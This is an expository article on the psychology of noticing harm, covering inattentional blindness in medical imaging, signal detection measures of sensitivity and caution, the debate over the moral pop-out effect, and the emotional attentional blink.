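# Moral Pop-Out, Inattentional Blindness and the Human Ability to Notice Harm

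## What it takes to notice a harm, and how noticing is measured

Noticing a harm means becoming aware of something that is hurting someone, or is likely to, and recognizing it as harmful. Psychologists have studied parts of this ability for decades. Some flash words briefly on a screen to test whether people identify moral words more often than matched non-moral ones, an effect called moral pop-out. Others give people an absorbing task and stage something odd or alarming in plain view to see whether they notice. Researchers in medicine and policing test how well trained people spot dangers in their own field. Whether AI assistants notice harm is now a question too, because people ask them to do a particular task with material that may contain something harmful.

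*Failures of Awareness*, a Noba teaching module, cites a national survey in which 78% of respondents agreed that people generally notice when something unexpected enters their field of view, even while they are paying attention to something else. Daily life does little to correct this belief because people usually never find out that they missed something.

### From a sign of harm to a report

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) begin *How did I miss that?* with the example of a radiologist who checks a patient's chest X-ray for pneumonia and correctly rules it out. The same image shows clear signs of lung cancer, which the radiologist fails to report. Radiologists call the cancer an incidental finding, meaning something important that they were not searching for.

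Four things have to happen before such a harm gets into a report:

1. A sign of the harm is available. It is on the image, and clear enough that someone looking for it could find it.
2. The sign reaches awareness.
3. The radiologist recognises it as a sign of harm, and does not take it for an old scar.
4. The radiologist reports it. A person might fail to do so out of doubt, or because the referring doctor asked only about pneumonia.

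*Empowering bystanders* (2026) summarises social psychology's classic model of helping, in which a bystander notices an event, interprets it as an emergency, takes responsibility, decides how to help and then acts. A failure at any step stops the process. The four steps above divide the early part of this sequence more finely and end at the report.

Attention is the use of limited mental resources to process some sensory information at the expense of the rest. Awareness of a thing is conscious experience of it, which normally lets a person say something about it. Attentional capture occurs when something a person was not looking for draws their attention, as when a shout makes a reader look up. An attentional set is the features or categories that a task leads a person to look for. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the example of a search for lung nodules,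 which guides attention towards whatever is small, white and round.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected thing while attending to something else. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for failures that meet strict criteria. The overlooked cancer might well not meet them, because radiologists know that a chest X-ray can show cancer. The distinction matters for preventing similar misses, because the remedy depends on the cause.

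### What a missing report leaves open

An experimenter who records only the final report cannot tell which step failed. The radiologist might not mention the cancer because they never looked at it, looked at it but saw nothing unusual, noticed it but judged it harmless, or suspected cancer but left it out of the report.

Availability is the easiest step to check, because researchers can ask someone to search for the sign. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found lesions in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, so poor visibility cannot explain most of the misses.

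Awareness is harder to measure. The usual method is to ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and to treat "no" as proof that they saw nothing. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested that assumption in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the simplest one, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with it near the edge of the display. Of 374 people, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of these people, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

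People may say "no" after glimpsing something because they doubt what they saw, expect a follow-up question they cannot answer, or worry that a "yes" will suggest they were neglecting the task. But the result concerns groups and does not show that any particular person saw the line. If everyone who said "no" either knew the side or guessed blindly, a score of 63.6% would mean that about 27% of them knew. They could also have reached that score if every one of them had a faint trace of the line. Nartker and colleagues think some degraded awareness is more likely than unconscious information, but they allow for both.

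Two other accounts explain the failure differently. On the "inattentional amnesia" account, people consciously see the object but do not store it in a form they can report later. On the "inattentional agnosia" account, they have some awareness of it but do not register it as new or noteworthy. Applied to harm, the second account would describe a person who saw a bruise or an odd payment but did not take it as a sign of anything.

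Eye tracking gives evidence that does not depend on what people say. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used it to classify the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. A miss counted as a search error if the radiologist's eyes never landed near the nodule, a recognition error if they rested within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they rested there longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

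The names do not quite match the four steps. In a "recognition error", the reader's eyes passed over the nodule but the reader did not pick it out from its background, which is closer to a failure of awareness. In a "decision error", the reader looked at the spot for a long time but did not call it a nodule, which is closer to a failure to recognise harm. If that reading is right, nearly half of the misses happened after a long look. But Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single time cut-off may put some errors in the wrong class. An eye tracker also cannot distinguish a reader who judged the spot harmless from one who was worried and kept quiet.

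### Separating ability from caution

People's answers to even a direct question about harm depend both on how well they can tell harm from its absence and on how sure they need to be before they report it. Researchers can separate the two with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. This requires some cases with the harm and some without, so that each answer falls into one of four classes. A hit is reporting a harm that is present, a miss is failing to report it, a false alarm is reporting a harm that is absent, and a correct rejection is not reporting a harm when it is absent.

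Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out the reasoning. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for harm. Harmful cases give more on average, but both kinds vary, so on a graph they form two overlapping bell curves. The observer sets a criterion, a level of evidence above which the answer is "yes". The distance between the peaks of the curves is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the criterion is written c. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of harmful cases that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that the observer reports as harmful):

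d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the curve's area to its left. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell harmful from harmless cases at all. A c of 0 puts the criterion midway between the two curves. The observer leans towards "no" when c is positive and towards "yes" when it is negative.

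Suppose that two observers judge the same set of cases.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.282 | −2.054 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.90 |

B misses twice as many harms as A but discriminates slightly better, because a percentage point corresponds to a larger change in z near 0% or 100% than near 50%. B's lower hit rate (60% rather than 80%) reduces d′ by 0.59, but B's lower false-alarm rate (2% rather than 10%) raises it by 0.77. If B reported harm more readily, so that B's false-alarm rate matched A's, B's hit rate would rise to about 85%. A miss rate alone therefore does not measure ability. The difference between the two d′ values is small, however. If each observer had judged only 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, the standard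 error of the difference would be about 0.39, twice the difference.

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. They also give no finite result for an observer who never raises a false alarm, because z of zero is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adding half a case to the counts.

Nartker and colleagues applied the method to the question "did you notice something?", which they also asked people whose display had nothing extra in it. They knew of no earlier study of inattentional blindness that had measured the criterion in this way. In their largest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display while, for most of them, a coloured shape crossed it for five seconds. Of the people shown a shape, 71% said they had noticed something, compared with about 7% of those who weren't shown one. These rates give a d′ of 2.01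 and a c of 0.45, which means people clearly leaned towards answering "no". With the same d′ and a c of 0, the formulas give about 84% hits and 16% false alarms. By this calculation, nearly half of the apparent blindness in the experiment came from caution about saying "yes".

Caution can also change while ability stays the same. According to *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), people who pictured the thing they were trying to detect became readier to say that it was there. Skinner and Giesbrecht raise the same issue about long watches, in which people detect fewer rare targets as time passes. Researchers have often attributed this to declining sensitivity. A decline in sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas greater caution lowers both. When false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart.

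### How common the harm is

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the harm is present. It does not enter the formulas for d′ and c, but for given hit and false-alarm rates it determines what share of an observer's reports are right. If 100 of 1,000 cases were harmful, observer A would catch 80 harms and raise 90 false alarms, and observer B would catch 60 and raise 18. If only 10 were harmful, A would catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms, so 8 of A's 107 reports would be right. B would catch 6 and raise about 20.

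How common a target is can also affect whether people find it. Wolfe and colleagues built a laboratory version of the incidental finding, in which people searched displays of photographs for three particular objects, such as one specific rabbit, and for any member of three broad categories, such as furniture. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the particular objects and 27% of the category members. In one condition of a second experiment, with 12 people, category members made up only a fifth of the targets, and people missed 5% of the particular objects and 37.5% of the category members. The loosely defined targets were easier to miss even when they were equally common, and making them rarer widened the gap. Someone casually watching for "anything dangerous" has a target that is both loosely defined and rare. However, miss rates alone do not show how much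 of the gap came from poorer discrimination.

The criterion an observer should set depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, and signal detection theory alone does not determine it. A missed cancer can kill the patient and bring a malpractice suit, which is a reason to report on slight evidence. On the other hand, Wolfe and colleagues cite a study of head scans from 5,800 patients in which about 10% showed a possible incidental finding. Doctors followed up about 3%, and most of those turned out to have no direct clinical consequences.

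## Whether moral words are seen more easily than other words

Moral pop-out suggests that people become aware of moral content more easily than other content. Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel, psychologists at New York University, reported the effect in 2014 after showing people words such as "kill" and "guilty" for a few hundredths of a second. Others have since found the same effect, but researchers disagree about its cause. Gantman and Van Bavel think that people are alert to moral matters because so much in social life depends on them. Their critics think that the moral words in the experiment make each other easier to recognise. If the critics are right, the effect would not help people notice a single sign of harm among unrelated things.

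### One trial of the experiment

The experiments use a lexical decision task, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a word. Nobody tells them that the researchers are interested in morality. In the version that Gantman and Van Bavel describe in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), each person sat alone in a dim room about 40 centimetres from a monitor. Each trial had four stages:

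1. A cross appeared in the centre of the screen for 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The wait varied at random so that people could not settle into a rhythm.
2. A string of letters appeared in the centre for 40 milliseconds, which was four frames on that monitor.
3. A row of ampersands, one for each letter, appeared for 200 milliseconds. This "mask" interrupts the processing of the letters, which would otherwise continue for a moment after they had gone.
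4. The screen stayed black until the person pressed one key for "word" or another for "nonword".

Each person judged 82 words and 81 nonwords in random order. Gantman told the podcast Opinion Science that she had built the word list in pairs, by taking a moral word and mentally subtracting the morality from it. She paired "kill" with "die", "should" with "could", and "hero" with "pilot". People see short and common words more easily, so the moral and nonmoral words had similar lengths and frequencies in English. A separate group of students rated each word's relevance to morality from 1 to 5. The moral words averaged 3.84 and the others 2.03.

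Many of the moral words don't name a harm. The list included "crime" and "evil", but also "innocent", "responsible", "god" and "religion".

The exposure has to be short, but not too short. In one of the 2016 experiments, the strings stayed on the screen for 20 to 100 milliseconds. People correctly identified 36% of the words at 20–30 milliseconds, 71% at 40–60 and 90% at 70–100. The lowest figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing because people who saw nothing tended to answer "nonword". In signal detection terms, they had a high criterion for saying "word".

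A small advantage for moral words is easiest to detect at intermediate exposures, close to the threshold of awareness, where people identify a word on some trials and miss it on others. At the shortest exposures, people see too little of the word for its meaning to make any difference, and at the longest, nearly everyone can read it.

### The size of the advantage

In three experiments, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014, *The moral pop-out effect*) found that people identified moral words more often than non-moral words when the words appeared near the threshold of perception, but not when they appeared too briefly to see or long enough to read easily. The moral words were also more emotionally arousing and more extreme, but when the researchers pooled the three experiments, neither difference explained the result, nor did how positive or negative the words were. Exposing people to harm beforehand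 did not change the size of the effect.

In the first of the two 2016 experiments, 79 students saw each string for 40 milliseconds. They identified 63% of the moral words and 58% of the non-moral words. If half of the 82 words were moral, they identified about two more moral words than non-moral words, out of 41 of each.

Converting the gap into units of d′, the measure of sensitivity, is easy here. A false alarm in this task means calling a nonword a word, and a nonword is neither moral nor non-moral. Both kinds of word therefore share one false-alarm rate, which cancels out when one d′ is subtracted from the other:

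d′(moral) − d′(non-moral) = z(0.63) − z(0.58) = 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13

The bell curve of evidence for moral words sits about an eighth of a standard deviation to the right of the curve for non-moral words, so a randomly drawn moral word would give stronger evidence than a randomly drawn non-moral word about 54 times in 100.

Because moral and non-moral words share one false-alarm rate, the experiments also cannot show whether people complete fragments into moral words more readily than into others. Someone who sees only "gui" and "y" might guess "guilty" and answer "word". If people make such guesses more often for moral words, they will score more hits on them, but they should also be fooled more often by nonwords such as "guilby". The nonwords in these experiments were scrambled letters from the real words, so the experiments could not detect that mistake. Nonwords one letter away from moral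 and non-moral words would test for it.

Gantman and Van Bavel had planned to test students until the end of the semester. After analysing the first 39, they judged the sample too small and added 40 more in a second semester. Each extra look at the data raises the risk of finding a statistically significant result by chance. Suppose researchers test for an effect that does not exist, once at half the final sample and again at the full sample, and accept a 5% risk of error each time. They will get a false positive about 8% of the time. To bring the total risk back to 5%, they would need a stricter cut-off of about 2.9% at each look.

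The experiment's pop-out effect easily passes the stricter test, because a gap that large relative to its standard error would arise by chance only a few times in a million. Adding participants midway is a much bigger problem for the experiment's other result, which concerned justice.

The choice of words may be another weakness. The statistical model accounted for similarity among one person's answers, but not among different people's answers to the same word. A few unusually visible words could therefore produce much of the gap, which was only about two words in 41. Gantman recalled on the podcast that when she tried the task herself, she could not make "god" invisible at any of the short exposures. She and Van Bavel did check several properties that affect how easily words are read, including the number of syllables and the number of other words that differ by one letter, and the effect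 remained after each check. An independent laboratory also found the effect with a longer list that added words such as "atrocity", "felony" and "adultery", so a few unusually visible words are probably not the whole explanation.

### Satisfied and frustrated justice motives

People notice food more when they are hungry than after they have eaten. Gantman and Van Bavel reasoned that a wish for justice might work the same way. If so, moral words should stand out more to people who have just learned of an unpunished crime than to people who have learned that the police caught the culprit.

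In Experiment 1, the students first spent a minute looking at a poster in the style of CrimeStoppers, an American programme that publicises crimes and takes anonymous tips. It showed the faces of 11 wanted men, with the word "arrested" printed across two of them for one group and eight for the other. In Experiment 2, 85 students read an invented *New York Times* article about a homeless man who went to help a woman being mugged, chased the attacker and died of stab wounds. The article ended with the killer either still free or held by the police without bail.

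The table shows the percentage of words people identified. The figures for Experiment 2 cover exposures of 40–60 milliseconds, and the last column is calculated from the group averages.

| | Moral words | Non-moral words | Gap in points | Gap in d′ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, everyone | 63% | 58% | 5 | 0.13 |
| Experiment 1, two arrested | 61% | 53% | 8 | 0.20 |
| Experiment 1, eight arrested | 65% | 62% | 3 | 0.08 |
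| Experiment 2, everyone | 75% | 67% | 8 | 0.23 |
| Experiment 2, killer free | 79% | 69% | 10 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, killer caught | 71% | 66% | 5 | 0.14 |

In both experiments, the gap was larger after the story of injustice. Gantman and Van Bavel considered whether the story had frightened people, since fear might sharpen vision in general. But the injustice groups were not significantly better at identifying words overall. The negative tone of some moral words did not explain the result either.

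The evidence for the influence of justice is much weaker than the evidence for pop-out itself. The difference between the two groups' gaps had a p-value of about 0.05 in Experiment 1, which is not significant after correcting for the extra look at the data. In Experiment 2, the p-value was 0.04 for the exposures near the threshold and 0.053 for the full test of whether the effect was confined to those exposures. The effect was in the same direction in both experiments, which adds some support.

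The two experiments differ in what changed, however. In Experiment 2, people who read that the killer had been caught identified fewer moral words than the other group (71% against 79%). In Experiment 1, people who saw eight arrests identified more moral words than those who saw two (65% against 61%), and the gap between moral and non-moral words shrank only because they improved even more on non-moral words. "Reduced detection of moral words" is therefore true of Experiment 1 only relative to the other words. The absolute rate matters more for knowing how often people notice a sign of harm, and it changed in opposite directions in the two experiments.

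### Clothing words pop out too

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, psychologists then both at Yale, independently repeated the experiment with a longer word list. They accept that people identify the moral words more often, but they dispute that morality has anything to do with it.

Their alternative is semantic priming, in which people recognise a word more easily after seeing related words. In the classic demonstration, from 1971, people recognised "nurse" faster and more accurately after "doctor" than after "butter". The usual explanation is that reading "doctor" activates its entry in memory, and this activation spreads to the entries of related words, making them easier to retrieve.

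The moral words in the pop-out experiments included "law", "justice", "crime", "convict", "guilty" and "jail". The non-moral words included "rule", "exchange", "steel", "confuse", "tired" and "house". Reading "crime" and "jail" makes "guilty" easier to recognize because the words are related, an advantage that unrelated words like "steel" and "tired" lack.

If moral words pop out because they are related to each other, then any group of related words should pop out. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, tested this by replacing the moral words with clothing words, such as "robe", "slippers" and "pajamas". People identified the clothing words more often than the unrelated words around them. Another experiment found the same effect with transport words, such as "car" and "passenger".

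The experiments were part of a larger argument that Firestone and Scholl set out in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They dispute more than 175 papers reporting that what people think, want or believe changes what they see. Some report that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, or that remembering a misdeed makes a room look darker. Firestone and Scholl contend that none of this work shows an effect on seeing itself. On moral pop-out, they point out that to recognise a word, the visual system has to process the letters and the mind has to find a match for them in memory. A word may be easier to recognise because its match is easier to find, even though the letters look no clearer.

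Gantman and Van Bavel objected, in one of the comments printed with the article, that Firestone and Scholl had not randomly assigned people to the moral, clothing and transport experiments, and had compared the results only by setting them side by side. That would be a serious flaw in a claim that the effects were equally large. But the main point of the clothing experiment rests on comparing clothing words with other words that the same people saw, which does not require random assignment across experiments.

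Another of their objections is harder to answer. If priming is at work, people should do better on a related word when the word before it was also related. Firestone and Scholl reported averages that fit this prediction for clothing and transport words, but they did not report the same averages for moral words. The clothing experiment therefore shows that relatedness *can* produce pop-out, but not that it did so for moral words.

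Gantman and Van Bavel also doubted that moral words are related the way "pilot" and "airport" are. "Kill" refers to a violent act and "just" to an abstract quality, so people may not store them together in memory. This is plausible for that pair, but much less so for "crime", "convict" and "jail". They added that one result can have several causes. People must draw on memory to read any word, and a strong interest in morality could give moral words a further advantage.

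Their own data offer two tests of the priming account. The first word in the experiment has no earlier words to prime it, so pop-out on the first trial would suggest another cause. In the 2016 paper, they report an effect on the first trial for the students who had seen two arrests (p = 0.002), but none for those who had seen eight (p = 0.53). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate comes from a regression on all the trials, with the first coded as zero, and so depends on the trend across the whole session as well as on responses to the first word. They called the analysis exploratory, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Everyone had also just spent a minute with a poster of wanted murderers, so even the first moral word was already primed. The second test is whether the effect grows as the session goes on, as it might if priming built up from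 word to word. Gantman told the podcast that it does not, but priming could also reach its full strength after a few words and then stay level.

The other test is the justice manipulation. The two posters were almost identical, but the one with eight arrests displayed the word "arrested" more often. Simple priming should therefore have helped people in that group see moral words at least as well as the other group, yet the advantage for moral words was smaller. But a murderer on the loose may stay on people's minds longer than a murderer in jail. Firestone (2019), in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, makes a similar argument about an experiment in which hungry people were better at identifying food words. If they were already thinking about food, the words were active in memory before anything appeared on the screen. Moral words could likewise have been active in the memory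 of people who had just read about a killer still at large.

Gantman and Van Bavel also argued that if moral words were merely easier to bring to mind, the advantage should appear at every exposure and not only near the threshold. But an advantage in memory cannot help when people have perceived almost nothing of the word, and at 70–100 milliseconds they were already right 90% of the time. A small advantage was still possible at these long exposures. If moral words had kept their advantage of 0.23 in d′ units, people would have identified about 92% of them and 88% of the others. However, some of the few remaining errors in any such task come from slips of the finger and lapses of concentration, which the meaning of a word does not prevent.

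The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gantman and Van Bavel conceded in 2016 that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it ready in memory, and Gantman has since said that some of the effect is probably priming. Firestone still held in 2019 that the words' relatedness explains the effect. He added that if priming counted as a change in perception, psychologists would have settled the matter in the 1970s.

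For noticing harm, it matters far more in practice whether the advantage of moral words depends on related words nearby than whether it comes from vision or memory. About a quarter of the strings in the experiment were moral words, so another one was never far away. A threat in a long file of routine correspondence has no related words nearby, so priming would do little to help a reader notice it, though a constant alertness to moral matters might still help.

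### What brain recordings add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can time it to within a few milliseconds. Gantman, Van Bavel and others used it in an experiment published in 2020. People again identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. About 200 milliseconds after the letters appeared, activity over the front of the head began to differ between words and nonwords. About 100 milliseconds later, activity over the left side towards the back began to differ between moral and non-moral words. Differences in how arousing the words were did not explain this.

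The order of events counts against the strongest version of the idea, that moral content affects the earliest stages of vision. Gantman accepts this, and said in the interview with Opinion Science that the advantage arises after the brain has told words from nonwords, as information is on its way into awareness. She also takes the result as evidence against a pure memory effect.

That last step is doubtful. Semantic priming usually shows up in brain recordings from about 300 milliseconds onwards, as the brain connects a word with its meaning. Researchers therefore can't tell from timing alone whether a difference between moral and non-moral words at that point arises because moral words matter more to people or because earlier moral words made later ones easier to retrieve. A better test would show the same people a mix of moral words and non-moral words, perhaps from cookery or sport, that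 are as closely related to each other as the moral words are. Researchers could also show each of several thousand people a single moral or non-moral word, so that no earlier word could prime it.

### Replications up to 2026

The basic effect has appeared in every published attempt described so far. Gantman and Van Bavel found it in three experiments in 2014, two in 2016 and an EEG experiment in 2020, and Firestone and Scholl found it while trying to explain it away. A replication by critics is stronger evidence than another from the original laboratory, because the critics had no stake in its success. However, as of late 2026, no independent team seems to have run a preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their sample size and analysis before collecting the data. Given how the first 2016 experiment grew, a preregistered study of the justice effect would be especially useful.

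Other groups have looked for early brain responses to moral content without repeating the flashed-word task. In the experiment reported in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, morally charged words produced a larger brain wave at about 200 milliseconds, roughly 100 milliseconds earlier than in the 2020 experiment, and the researchers linked it to moral pop-out. But a wave at that time may reflect unpleasantness more than morality. *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing* (2017) cites an experiment in which the wave was larger for more unpleasant moral dilemmas and its size correlated with people's ratings of unpleasantness.

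The newest study, *Automatic detection of moral information* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on harm. It recorded the visual mismatch response, a signal that the brain produces automatically when a sequence of stimuli changes. Only immoral stimuli set off an early mismatch response, and it was equally strong whether or not the stimuli mattered for the person's task. This looks like a special sensitivity to wrongdoing, which the flashed-word experiments did not find. In those experiments, "hero" counted as a moral word just as "kill" did, and negative words had at most a slight advantage over positive ones. But a brain response does not show that the person became aware of anything, and the mismatch experiment did not test whether people identify immoral things more often.

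### From flashed words to real harm

Gantman compares moral pop-out to the way hikers react to a brown, curved shape on the path. Mistaking a snake for a stick can do much more harm than the reverse, so it is safer to see snakes too readily. She suggests that moral mistakes are similarly harmful, for instance for a new student who has not yet learned how seriously a college takes plagiarism. In signal detection terms, this is an argument for a low criterion, which brings false alarms. Moral pop-out experiments have measured only the hits, not how often people "see" something moral that is not there.

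The conditions of the task also differ from those in which people usually miss harm. Participants look straight at the spot where the word will appear, know that it is coming, and have nothing else to do, but they see it only briefly. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer while checking for pneumonia has plenty of time but is attending to something else. The advantage for moral words is already gone when they are shown for a tenth of a second, and most signs of harm stay in view for far longer. Testing whether moral content can draw attention away from another task requires a different kind of experiment.

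Even under these favourable conditions, the students in Experiment 1 failed to identify 37% of the moral words, compared with 42% of the others. A five-point improvement could matter across millions of readers scrolling past headlines, the everyday setting Gantman has in mind, but it hardly changes the chance that one person will notice one warning sign.

A correct answer in the task also doesn't mean that the person recognised anything as moral, since they only had to decide that "guilty" was a word. To notice harm, people usually have to work out that something is wrong from things that carry no moral label, such as a bruise in an odd place or a series of transfers out of an elderly customer's account. Gantman and Van Bavel thought it too early to extend their findings beyond words, but they pointed to a related experiment in which researchers showed a different image to each eye, so that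 the two competed for awareness. Neutral faces stayed in awareness longer if people had earlier heard bad gossip about them, for example that the person had told a racist joke at a party. The viewers knew about the wrongdoing before they saw the face, and the photograph itself showed no sign of it.

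## Whether moral and threatening content draws attention away from a task

Unlike the participants in a moral pop-out experiment, someone checking a spreadsheet for arithmetic errors is busy with another task. If one row contains a payment that suggests fraud, they will probably miss it unless it draws their attention away from the sums.

Psychologists have tested whether moral words, shocking pictures, the faces of people with bad reputations and dangerous animals draw attention away from a task. Emotional and threatening things tend to attract attention, but often only briefly, and most people who are busy with something else can still miss an unexpected threat. It is much less clear whether moral meaning attracts any attention beyond what emotion does.

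### Moral words in a rapid stream

Researchers can test what people notice when their attention is busy by showing them a rapid stream of words or pictures. The items appear one at a time in the same place, about ten a second, so that each one masks the one before. As *Do emotion-induced blindness and the attentional blink share underlying mechanisms* (2017) explains, people can usually pick out a single target from such a stream. They often miss the second of two targets when it comes less than half a second after the first, a lapse called the attentional blink. A common explanation is that the mind is still processing the first target when the second arrives. If people report some kinds of second target more often than others, those kinds probably need less attention or attract more of it.

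In *Attentional capture helps explain why moral and emotional content go viral*, Brady, Gantman and Van Bavel (2020) used this method in two laboratory experiments because scrolling through social media resembles watching a rapid stream. Their own Scientific American article, *Why Moral Emotions Go Viral Online*, describes the set-up. People watched a fast series of invented tweets whose hashtags were moral words ("crime", "mercy", "right"), emotional words ("afraid", "love", "weep"), words that were both ("abuse", "honor", "spite") or neutral words ("coast", "novel", "maze"). The first three groups all captured more attention than the neutral words, even when people had just been attending to an earlier target.

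The main result compares moral and emotional words with neutral ones, so it does not show that moral words have an advantage over emotional ones. Differences in how arousing the words were did not fully explain the pattern, which leaves some room for an effect of morality itself. But Firestone and Scholl's objection to moral pop-out applies here too. "Crime" and "mercy" share a theme, unlike "coast" and "maze", so the moral words could have made each other easier to recognise.

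People had been told to report the second target as well. The experiments therefore suggest that people can notice a moral word when their attention is divided between two things they are looking for. They don't test whether a moral word would distract someone who was looking for something else.

### From the laboratory to Twitter

In their third study, the researchers analysed nearly 50,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change that contained words from the experiments. They scored each tweet by how much attention its words had captured in the laboratory. Tweets with higher scores tended to get more retweets, even though the people who retweeted them had not taken part in the experiments. The words that captured the most attention included "lewd", "kill", "evil", "faith" and "sin".

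The number of tweets makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The word "evil" added the same amount to the score of every tweet containing it, and *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) describes the set of words as small, so a few popular words could have had a large influence on the result. The tweets also differed in many ways besides these words. People who write "evil" may hold stronger opinions or have more partisan followers, and either could lead to more retweets even if the word didn't capture anyone's attention.

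Other research better estimates how strongly such words are associated with sharing, though it did not measure attention. In an earlier analysis of more than 500,000 tweets, each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more sharing. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion* repeated that analysis with 849,266 messages and found about 15%. It also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, for an average of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. A message with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none if each word added 12%, and about 73% more at the original 20%.

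The figure also depends heavily on who is writing. During the 2016 presidential campaign, each moral-emotional word was associated with 27% more retweets for Donald Trump but only 2% more for Hillary Clinton, which was not distinguishable from no effect. If these words spread mainly because they attract attention, they should have increased retweets for both candidates. Brady and colleagues think attention is only part of the explanation, and that people also share moral outrage to support their own side and to look good to its members.

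### When one alarming item hides the next

Attention that goes to one thing is not available for another, so an alarming item can make people miss what follows it. Researchers have put emotional items in three different places in the rapid stream:

| The emotional item is | People were told to report it | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The second of two targets | Yes | They report it more often than a neutral second target |
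| The first of two targets | Yes | They miss the second target more often |
| An extra item before a single target | No | They miss the target more often |

*Emotional Climate Images Capture Attention* (Wallace, Markley and colleagues, 2026) describes the second result as the standard laboratory demonstration that emotional things capture attention. The last row gives stronger evidence of unwanted capture, because people have no reason to attend to the extra item and do worse if they do. Psychologists call the effect in that row emotion-induced blindness or the emotional attentional blink.

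Steven Most, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, has proposed with colleagues that an emotional picture and a target close to it in time and place compete for processing, often at the target's expense. In *Beyond perceptual judgment*, Most (2017) used the effect to argue against Firestone and Scholl's view that thoughts and feelings do not change what people see. He argued that if a disturbing picture can keep people from seeing the next one at all, then emotion does shape perception, and calling the role of attention "peripheral" is not enough. On either view, the person misses the target, so the practical result for noticing harm is the same.

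A picture of something harmful does not always have this effect. PsyPost's *Investigating the emotional attentional blink* (2024) describes an experiment with 40 students who had lived through Hurricane Harvey, which hit Houston in 2017. They had to identify pictures of fruit in a rapid stream of images that also included unpleasant pictures and pictures of Houston before or after the hurricane. The unpleasant pictures made the students miss the fruit. The hurricane pictures did so only weakly, if at all, even though the hurricane had happened in the students' own city. A flooded street may be less shocking than the pictures psychologists usually choose for these experiments, or the memory may have become less upsetting after a few years.

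Santacroce (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of the Emotional Attentional Blink*, also found that the effect was weaker than researchers had assumed and depended partly on how much the emotional picture stood out visually. This complicates the comparison with real harm, because a picture full of blood is both upsetting and bright red. An experimenter has to separate the effects of the two before concluding that the picture's meaning drew people's attention.

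Each trial in a rapid-stream experiment lasts a few seconds at most. PsyPost's *Negative images hijack attention and linger in memory, new study shows* describes a longer task, in which 64 people spent 9.6 minutes responding to digits shown on top of emotional pictures. The negative pictures drew attention away from the digits, but with this layout people could hardly avoid looking at both.

Emotion-induced blindness would matter most to someone who has to look at many things quickly, such as a person screening violent images. One horrifying image could make them miss a less obvious sign of harm in the next. Someone reading a file at their own pace can stop after a shock and go back, so a half-second lapse need not make them miss anything.

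### Faces with a bad reputation

A harmful person does not necessarily look harmful. In the gossip experiment that Gantman and Van Bavel cited, Eric Anderson and three colleagues (2011) tested whether knowing about someone's bad behaviour makes their face more visible. Showing a different image to each eye produces binocular rivalry, in which people usually see each image in turn for a few seconds and cannot simply choose between them. As *Binocular rivalry reveals differential face processing in congenital prosopagnosia* summarises, high contrast and movement help an image dominate, and faces with an emotional expression stay visible for longer than neutral ones.

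Anderson's team first showed people neutral faces with captions. Some captions described bad behaviour ("threw a chair at his classmate"), some good behaviour ("helped an old lady across the street") and some neither ("passed a man on the street"). The faces later appeared without captions in the rivalry task. The faces previously paired with bad behaviour stayed in awareness longer than the others.

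They also stayed there longer than faces paired with good or bad information that was not about social behaviour, so a general preference for anything negative does not easily explain the result. But the researchers did not separate immoral behaviour from other bad social behaviour, so the experiment could not show that morality was responsible.

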